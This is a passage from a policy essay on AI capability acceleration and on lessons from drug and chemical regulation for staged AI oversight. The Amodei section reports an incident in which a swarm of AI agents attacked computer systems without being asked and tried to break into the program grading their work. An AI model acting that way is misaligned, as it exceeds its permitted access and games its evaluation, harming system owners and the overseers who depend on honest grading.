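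Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's researchers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, explains Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, better methods must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute, so they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

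rate of improvement in methods ∝ (labour × computing power for experiments)^½

With computing power held fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff guessed about twelve in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The result depends heavily on assuming equal weights, but it shows why a twofold change in an index can reflect a much larger change in how people work. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, which may have been correct at the time.

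### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed two of them in 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely, and this omission turned out to matter most.

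The next check, in June, gave little cause for alarm. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged it a "roughly on-trend" advance, and thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on background trends and a little information from Anthropic.

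Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version seen by METR gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

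The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, whether observed or expected. In early November the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had, based on expected progress. METR's range of plausible values ran from 1.3 to 3. When the measurement is that imprecise, a company and its evaluator can disagree in good faith for months about whether a duty has begun. A law with such a threshold would need to specify who decides in the meantime, and whether the duty applies when the estimate is close to the threshold.

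### Mathematics

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Olympiad problems have known answers, and nobody could be sure the skill would carry over to research.

One baseline for research comes from a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reported that 111 of the problems moved from "open" to "solved" over the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of the solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered.

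The pace changed in the second half of 2026. In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the text it generated to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an existing OpenAI model. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

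*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, it counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The record for any earlier year was four, so the new annual rate was sixteen times as high.

There was some public warning. The Olympiad came more than a year before the October release, and Astra's ten solutions came two months before it. Still, the scale of the release astonished specialists. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected reactions within three days, including one from Tim Santens, who described one of the results as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". The respondents are not a representative sample, but they include mathematicians who had worked on these very questions.

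A proof counts only if every step holds, so steadily improving reliability could explain part of the leap. But that steady improvement would have been little help to a regulator. If a dangerous ability had followed the same course, two months would have passed between the first striking demonstration and hundreds of results, less time than a US agency usually needs to amend a regulation.

### Cybersecurity

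The evidence on hacking is harder to interpret. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August analysis by METR, compares the number of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) disclosed in 2026 with the numbers from earlier years. Disclosures rose, and for two widely used open-source programs, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the additional disclosures were marked as AI-assisted. For the Firefox browser, Microsoft's products and the large general databases, only a small share of the rise was credited to AI. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws.

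These are real-world counts, and the successive models were not compared using the same targets, tools and budget. More disclosures could therefore mean that models became better at finding flaws, or that more people started using them to look. People who find flaws with AI may also not credit it. The slower growth in exploited flaws is mildly reassuring, though exploitation might lag behind discovery. Public databases cannot show whether one model can do something that its predecessor could not, so an authority would have to require a controlled comparison to find out.

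### Broad indices and particular skills

Broad indices also showed a change, though a modest one compared with the mathematics count. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures clearly accelerated starting around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

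On November 20, METR extended its time-horizon tests with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet over a year, performance at designing evaluations had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

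An index combines so many skills that it can stay fairly smooth while one of them leaps. In a simple average of fifty tests, a model that went from 0% to 100% on one would gain only two points. If that test concerned biological weapons, those two points would matter more than all the rest. Forecasters who extrapolated the averages in 2026 were wrong about the speed, but their larger problem was that they could not have learned from any average which skill would leap next. A law triggered by a general index would therefore also need separate tests for the few abilities that lawmakers fear most.

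### Did the models' underlying ability change?

Some readers of METR's report doubt that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

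METR's figures are compatible with this. When it included every developer's models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. It also accepted that factors other than AI had mattered in late 2025. The remaining disagreement is over why the faster pace continued through 2026, and METR's evidence for its answer is secret.

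A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. An index of the best available model can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. The revenue also matters in itself because it pays for more computing power.

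The number of problems attempted explains the October results in mathematics better than heavy spending on each problem does. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on about 9% of them. At the same rate, a trial with 40 problems would have yielded around four results and attracted much less attention. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of problems.

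The sceptics' argument matters for forecasting and for the choice of trigger. If tools, staff and the number of attempts produce much of the gain, a threshold based on training compute will miss that gain. But the argument gives little reason to worry less about the danger, because an attacker with better tools and more attempts is as dangerous as one with a better model.

### Amodei's change of mind

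Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

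Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

Amodei has an interest in this view, since he runs a company that sells these models and its rivals would have to follow the same rules. METR's finding two months later supports his first reason, although METR worked from data that Anthropic chose to share. His forecast about the internet rests on his own judgment. Still, as a chief executive he has access to evidence that outsiders lack, and his view of the speed of progress was closer to METR's eventual estimate than that of the forecasters who had expected a speed-up of 1.3 times or less.

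### Warning inside and outside the company

Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have seen a single step up with Mythos, a model family introduced in 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models make that reading untenable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A single step, which the public data alone would have favoured, calls for rules that require a thorough check whenever a company introduces a new class of model, while a steeper trend calls for more frequent checks from then on.

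METR could place unreleased models on the timeline because Anthropic told it when each one became available to most employees. A model can help build its successor from that day, though the public may not hear about the model for months, if ever. A legal duty that starts at public release would therefore miss this period of internal use.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real concern, since publishing the details might speed up the progress that worries people. METR could disclose the redactions and where they mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

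Many forecasters revised their views only after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration openly. The complaint is partly fair, but the companies had a stake in the acceleration they described, and outsiders couldn't check their claims. In August, an official with only the public risk report would have read that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, while the private version contained figures that came to 1.97. A confidential duty to report to an authority would have given that official the 1.97 figure without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

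## Drug law: small trials first, then permission

American drug law has used two of the tools described earlier. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug if it notified the government, waited, and received no objection. Since 1962, it has needed approval. The first tests on people still follow a notify-and-wait rule, but they involve few people, and the groups grow as evidence comes in. Drugs pose a problem much like that of abrupt capabilities, since a substance that looked harmless in every earlier test can prove dangerous the first time a person takes it.

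### The 1938 Act

In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common drug for streptococcal infections. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 crates. After doctors reported deaths, nearly all the inspectors and chemists of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went to retrieve what was left. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts the episode as a precedent.

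The drug killed 107 people. Massengill had not tested it for toxicity, but no law required the company to. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Massengill's only legal offence was calling the product an elixir, a name reserved for solutions in alcohol.

In June 1938 the US Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company now had to file an application with its safety tests, the drug's ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government refused it or postponed the date, to the 180th day at the latest. The government could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe, or if it had too little information to decide.

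This was a notify-and-wait rule that divided the burden of proof in an unusual way. The company had to supply evidence of safety, and an official who found the evidence insufficient could reject the drug without showing that it had hurt anyone. But if no official acted in time, the company could start selling the drug. The power to refuse for lack of information is very useful against a danger that nobody has yet observed, provided that an official reviews the evidence before the deadline.

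### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later she received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill that Europeans had been taking since about 1957. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors assigned her the application because she was new and they expected no problems with a sleeping pill. Merrell, the American applicant, wanted to start selling the drug by Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

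Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. It contained about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The reviewers could declare an application incomplete if they listed specific deficiencies, and the company then had to supply more information and resubmit. Every application prompted a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, because the staff feared that someone would forget and the drug would go on sale automatically. Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

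Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, she wondered what several months might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to do a fuller study but offered to put a warning on the label. In November 1961 the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug, which doctors in Germany had linked to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

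Kelsey said the FDA's objections to thalidomide were theoretical and rested largely on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. She had not predicted that children would be born without arms or legs. This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the company, because a reviewer can then hold back a product without naming the injury it will cause. However, the delay helped mainly because Europeans kept taking the drug and their doctors eventually recognised the harm. A waiting period achieves much less if nobody gathers evidence during it.

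The sixty-day rule also applied only to sales. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "trials", and some of them heard that it would soon be on sale and that they need not keep careful records. The FDA had seen a list of thirty or forty investigators and assumed it was complete. The agency later traced about seventeen affected births in the United States, about half of them from drugs obtained overseas and the rest from these trial supplies. The FDA historian John Swann told Smithsonian Magazine, in *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, that the 1938 law permitted distribution for testing but gave little detail on how anyone should oversee it.

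### Approval from 1962

Congress had argued over drug reform for five or six years before the *Washington Post* reported the thalidomide story. Kelsey recalled that the opposition then disappeared almost at once and the new law passed unanimously.

The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* barred companies from selling a new drug until the government approved it. The government had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agreed to more time. If officials missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Officials could suspend an approval immediately if they found an imminent hazard to public health.

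The power to suspend mattered because permission had been hard to take back. The 1938 Act required notice and a hearing before officials could suspend a drug, even if patients were already dying. Kelsey described withdrawal under that law as a tedious procedure, which made it important to settle every doubt before the drug went on sale.

Under the new default, some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them, and nobody can easily identify them. Sunstein raised this objection to the precautionary principle. Drug law partly addresses the problem by letting small numbers of people take a drug long before the government has enough evidence to approve it for everyone.

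### How exposure grows in human trials

Before the first human trial, a company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then submits an "investigational new drug" application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects. The agency can let it start earlier.

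The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one that has started. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds for a hold, including an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and too little information to assess the risk. Officials can issue a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to review the response.

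A company may begin a trial if it hears nothing from the FDA for 30 days. If the FDA issues a hold, the company may not give the drug to new participants until the agency tells it that the trial can proceed. The FDA therefore needs to act quickly only when deciding whether to issue a hold, and it can take longer over the difficult cases. In 1987 the agency acknowledged in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the procedure gave reviewers little time to decide.

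Trials then usually proceed through three phases. The numbers below come from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| Stage | People who usually take the drug | Main purpose | If the FDA stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | Find side effects as the dose rises | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug works, and find common short-term risks | The trial continues |
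| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh overall benefits and risks | The trial continues |
| Sale | Anyone with a prescription | Treatment | The drug stays off the market |

Small trials find common harms but miss rare ones. If a drug injures a share f of the people who take it, a trial with n people will include at least one injury with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

An injury that affects one person in ten has an 88% chance of appearing in a trial with 20 people. One that affects one person in a thousand has only an 8% chance of appearing among 80 people, but a 95% chance among 3,000. The early phases therefore reveal the most common dangers while few people are taking the drug. Finding rarer ones usually takes larger trials or monitoring after approval.

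### TGN1412: a failed prediction

On March 13, 2006, six healthy young men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Suntharalingam and Panoskaltsis (2006), doctors at the hospital that treated them, report that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but some had lasting injuries.

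The dose had looked very cautious because monkeys had shown no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the volunteers received one five-hundredth of that. Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* compares the company's calculation with two others that start from the drug's expected effect on human cells.

| Starting point | Calculation | First dose (mg per kg) |
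|---|---|---|
| Highest dose with no observed harm in animals | 50, converted to a human equivalent of 16, then divided by 160 for safety | 0.1 |
| Effect of a related antibody on human T cells in the laboratory | Lowest concentration that made the cells multiply | about 0.003 |
| Binding to the drug's target in people | Dose that would occupy about 10% of the targets | about 0.001 |

The drug's target is CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells. The share of targets that the drug occupies is roughly C/(C + K), where C is the concentration of unbound drug and K is the concentration that fills half the targets. By Sims's figures, for a 70-kilogram man who received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, C was about 17.8 nanomoles per litre and K was 1.88, so the drug would have occupied about 90% of the targets. That may be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 activated its target.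 A dose based on this calculation would have been about a hundredth of what the men received.

The safety factor of 160 was large, but it was applied to a figure from monkeys, which reacted much less strongly than people. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, suggests that a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the target may explain this. It adds that researchers did too few tests on human cells and should have paid more attention to a slight immune reaction in the monkeys. Similarly, if developers test a small AI model and add a safety margin for a larger one, the margin helps if the larger model is more capable in the same way, but may be worthless if it works differently.

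The timing made the error worse. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that the first infusion began at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Two other volunteers in the group were to receive a placebo. Symptoms started one to two hours after the infusion, so by the time the first man could show any, all the others had received the drug. A simple formula describes what happened:

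people exposed before the first warning ≈ 1 + (time until harm appears ÷ time between doses).

The men received their doses about 12 minutes apart, so by the formula, six people would have been dosed by the time harm appeared, even if it had appeared after exactly one hour. If the organisers had waited a day between the first volunteer and the second, only one would have been. The wait could not have protected the first man, but it would probably have spared the other five, even with the same mistaken dose.

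Nobody who reviewed the plan insisted on a gap between infusions. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the intervals and called the balance of benefits and risks favourable. The ethics committee asked about payment, tuberculosis screening and the wording of the information sheet, but not about giving eight people an infusion within two hours. An immunologist's response on the company's letterhead named the exact reaction that occurred but judged the risk to be low, and the reviewers relied on that judgement.

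CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group recommended giving the first dose in such trials to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted every plan for a first trial to justify the interval between participants. The FDA now cites simultaneous dosing as an example of a reason for a clinical hold when a drug has a high potential for an unpredictable, acute reaction.

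The rules on dose changed too. Under the European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline, revised in 2017, the first dose for healthy volunteers should be below the level expected to have the intended effect, unless researchers can give strong reasons for a higher one. Researchers must plan each increase and limit how far the dose can rise at each step. They should choose smaller steps where the response rises steeply with dose or where they are unsure how it rises. They must also consider whether they could detect harm before it became serious or irreversible.

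If the TGN1412 trial had started at 0.001 milligrams per kilogram and at most tripled the dose each time, it would have needed five increases to reach 0.1. Each increase would have given the researchers another chance to notice a reaction and stop. A reaction could still go from mild to severe within a single tripling, just as an AI model's risks could jump within a single scaling step. But if researchers also test each dose on a small group, an unexpected jump injures one or two people, and the researchers do not have to predict where it will occur.

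The interval between volunteers must also be long enough for the harm to appear. Waiting a day works for a reaction that starts within two hours, but it would not have exposed thalidomide's worst effects, which became visible only at birth.

### Adaptive licensing

Phased trials still end in a single decision to approve or refuse a drug. In 2012, Hans-Georg Eichler of the EMA and colleagues proposed making that decision gradual too, an approach they called adaptive licensing. *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*, a 2025 account of the project, traces the idea to an earlier scheme called progressive licensing.

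*Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe* explains that the early approval covers a restricted group of patients. The company collects evidence from trials and ordinary use before the regulator widens access. All sides agree on the plan before any patient is treated outside a trial, so they don't have to improvise if the results are bad.

The EMA ran a pilot of the scheme from 2014 to 2016. What began as adaptive licensing had come to be called adaptive pathways by the time Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) published *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*. The main argument for it, which *The Iterative Development of Medicines Through the European Medicine Agency's Adaptive Pathway* stresses, is that people with untreatable diseases cannot wait for a process that often takes more than ten years. The main objection is that earlier access means weaker evidence.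 *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation* acknowledges that this increases the risk for regulators and for the insurers and health services that pay for the drug.

Restricting the first group also has two practical problems. Doctors can often prescribe an authorised drug to patients outside the approved group, and a company already earning money from a drug has less reason to hurry a study that might end its sales. The United States' long experience with early approval shows how serious the second problem can be.

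### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on surrogate measures, such as a shrinking tumour, that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run confirmatory trials to check whether the benefit is real. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that the studies behind these early approvals are often small and lack a control group. Nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 did not have completed confirmatory trials.

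The completed trials had mixed results. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022, found a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found a significant effect. An earlier paper, *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*, found confirmed survival gains for 19 of 87 uses still on the American market.

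Some confirmatory trials were not designed to answer the original question. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial again used surrogate measures. Such a trial can confirm that a drug shrinks tumours without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

Defenders can reply that a drug may still be useful without a demonstrated survival gain. Survival takes years to measure, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which hides part of its effect. On a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that also considers other benefits, 46 of 98 confirmatory trials showed a high clinical benefit. Drugs with a proven survival gain took a median of about two years to move from early to full approval, compared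 with almost four for the others. If the FDA had required the final evidence first, patients would have waited at least that much longer for some valuable drugs.

I find the delays harder to defend than the disappointing results. A system that approves drugs on weak evidence will approve some that do not work, which is justified only if it finds them quickly.

The dispute over Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm brought this problem to public attention. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. Only one of two large trials had suggested that it slowed patients' decline. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers had voted against treating that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three advisers resigned after the approval.

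The FDA argued that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients, who had no treatment that slowed the disease. Critics objected that earlier drugs had removed plaques without helping anyone, and that Biogen had until 2030, nine years after approval, to finish its confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The FDA's reasoning was plausible, since a related drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, but nine years is a long time to sell a treatment before confirming that it works.

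In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. Companies must also now report on progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. An AI law that allowed early, limited use would need similar provisions from the start. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the permission lapses unless the developer has produced the promised evidence.

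### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for systems in which a company cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments. Its plan for AI borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need authorisation before a training run above a large compute threshold, and would have to estimate how the model's capabilities would develop. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify the conditions under which the developer could deploy it.

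The case for such a system is that developers know much more about their models than governments do, and a company that needs permission has a strong reason to share what it knows. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so the regulator would have few applicants. The plan begins before training because thieves can steal a model before its release, as Anderljung and colleagues also warned. Drug law can usually wait until the first human dose, since an untested compound in a laboratory endangers few people.

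*Certified Safe* acknowledges several obstacles. The regulator would need a complete list of requirements for a safe release and reliable experiments to test each one, and neither exists yet. A compute threshold might apply to many safe models. Companies might use a model internally without permission, and the process could slow American innovation.

The FDA judges a drug under the conditions of use on its label, so a trial can test whether a certain dose helps patients with a certain disease. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable label. A regulator could approve it for customer service, but the same model might also write malicious software.

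Developers cannot reduce a model's ability to a hundredth for early users the way doctors can reduce a dose for early patients. They can limit the number of users, the tools the model can operate and how long it runs, which reduces exposure but doesn't work like a smaller dose. A drug trial with 80 people can do only limited damage because the injuries fall mostly on participants, whereas one of 80 users of an AI model could harm thousands of people who never agreed to take part.

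Small pilots are also unlikely to reveal deliberate misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a pilot with 3,000 ordinary users has about a 0.3% chance of including such a person. A pilot with no attacks would therefore provide almost no evidence about the danger of wide release. Developers need testers who try to misuse the model, as well as a gradual increase in users.

Researchers can use control groups to study some AI risks. For example, they can give half of a group of novices access to a model, ask everyone to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the results. They cannot do this for effects on a whole society, such as those of an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because there is no second society for comparison.

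Whether a developer can recall a model depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access within minutes, far faster than FDA inspectors could collect bottles of elixir in 1937. Published weights, like those of LLaMA, cannot be recalled.

Several features of drug law carry over to AI. A developer could notify an authority before the first use of a new model, including internal use, and wait 30 days. If the authority objected, the developer would have to stay within the existing limits until it received permission to continue. The authority would need to prove only that the developer had not supplied enough information to assess the risk, not that the model was dangerous. Access could then widen in steps, spaced far enough apart for likely problems to appear and be investigated.

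Such a system might not detect a dangerous ability that appeared between two checks. But only a small, vetted group would have access to the model at first, and the developer would need positive evidence before going further. This would give more protection than the automatic permission of the 1938 Act.

Full approval would be a much heavier burden. The FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug application, according to *Certified Safe*, and that comes after years of trials. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs would grow two- to threefold during such a review. A more proportionate design would use the 30-day rule for limited access and reserve approval for irreversible steps, above all publishing a highly capable model's weights.

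## Chemical law: duties that grow with tonnage

Chemical law comes closer than drug law to tying duties directly to scale. In the European Union, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must give the authorities results from a set of safety tests, with more tests required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The United States reviews new chemicals one at a time before production starts but requires no particular test beforehand.

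### Registration in the European Union

The EU's 2006 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) has a central rule titled "No data, no market". Under it, companies may not make, import or sell a substance in quantities of one tonne or more a year until they have registered it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Each company counts only its own tonnage.

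To register, a company submits a dossier of test results. The lowest tonnage band has a standard list of tests, and each higher band adds another, according to reachonline.eu's *Annex VI*.

| Tonnes a year | Main tests and duties added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties such as melting point and flammability; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term poisoning; effects on water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down easily |
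| 10 to 100 | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; 28 days of repeated doses in animals; a first screen for effects on reproduction; short-term effects on fish; a safety report covering each use |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses; harm to the fetus; long-term effects on aquatic life; breakdown in water, soil and sediment; build-up in fish |
| 1,000 or more | Harm to the fetus in a second species; a fuller study of reproduction; long-term effects on soil and sediment organisms; in some cases, a cancer study |

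Companies must also submit any other relevant information they hold, according to ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017). For older substances in the lowest band, reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* requires only the physical data unless the substances meet certain criteria for concern.

ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. If it does not object, the company may go ahead, so this is a notify-and-wait rule with compulsory testing. ECHA examines the science in some dossiers later, while the substances are on sale.

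### One substance from 0.5 to 1,200 tonnes

Suppose a company invents a solvent and sells 0.5 tonnes of it in the first year. It does not have to register, though it must still label any hazards it knows about. The next year it has orders for 4 tonnes, so it completes the first list of tests, registers and waits three weeks.

In the fourth year, production reaches 30 tonnes. Under Article 12 (reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Title II*), the company must tell ECHA "immediately" what additional information it needs for the new band. The company then arranges the second list of tests and updates its dossier, and it can keep selling the solvent in the meantime.

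At 250 tonnes, in the seventh year, the company needs the 90-day animal study but must send ECHA a proposal before starting it. ECHA asks the public whether anyone already has the data, to avoid repeating an animal experiment unnecessarily. ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision, and the study then takes many more months to arrange, run and write up. By the time the results arrive, the company may have sold hundreds of tonnes a year for two years. The same delay occurs at 1,200 tonnes, where the dosing alone for a cancer study in rats would take two years.

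If production instead jumps from 8 tonnes to 1,200 in a single year, the company crosses three thresholds. It must then complete three lists of tests on a solvent that is already in wide use, because REACH does not require it to hold production at 10 tonnes until the second list is complete. A danger that only the later tests can reveal would therefore be found after most of the exposure had begun.

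### The American premanufacture notice

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, its uses and the expected volume, and includes any test data the company has, but TSCA doesn't require a minimum set of data. EPA once estimated that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety tests, so its reviewers rely heavily on predictions from similar chemicals, which are least reliable when the new chemical behaves differently from those it resembles.

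*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* notes that the original Act also limited EPA's ability to collect the missing data. Before ordering tests, EPA generally had to show either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests, or that companies made it in substantial quantities. Under the first condition, officials needed evidence of danger before they could ask for it, which is the same problem that abrupt AI capabilities pose.

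A second tool, the significant new use rule, lets EPA declare by regulation that a particular use of a chemical is new and significant, such as spraying a substance that companies have so far kept in closed tanks. Anyone who wants to start that use must notify EPA 90 days ahead. When EPA has imposed conditions only on a chemical's first manufacturer, it can also use these rules to extend those conditions to other companies.

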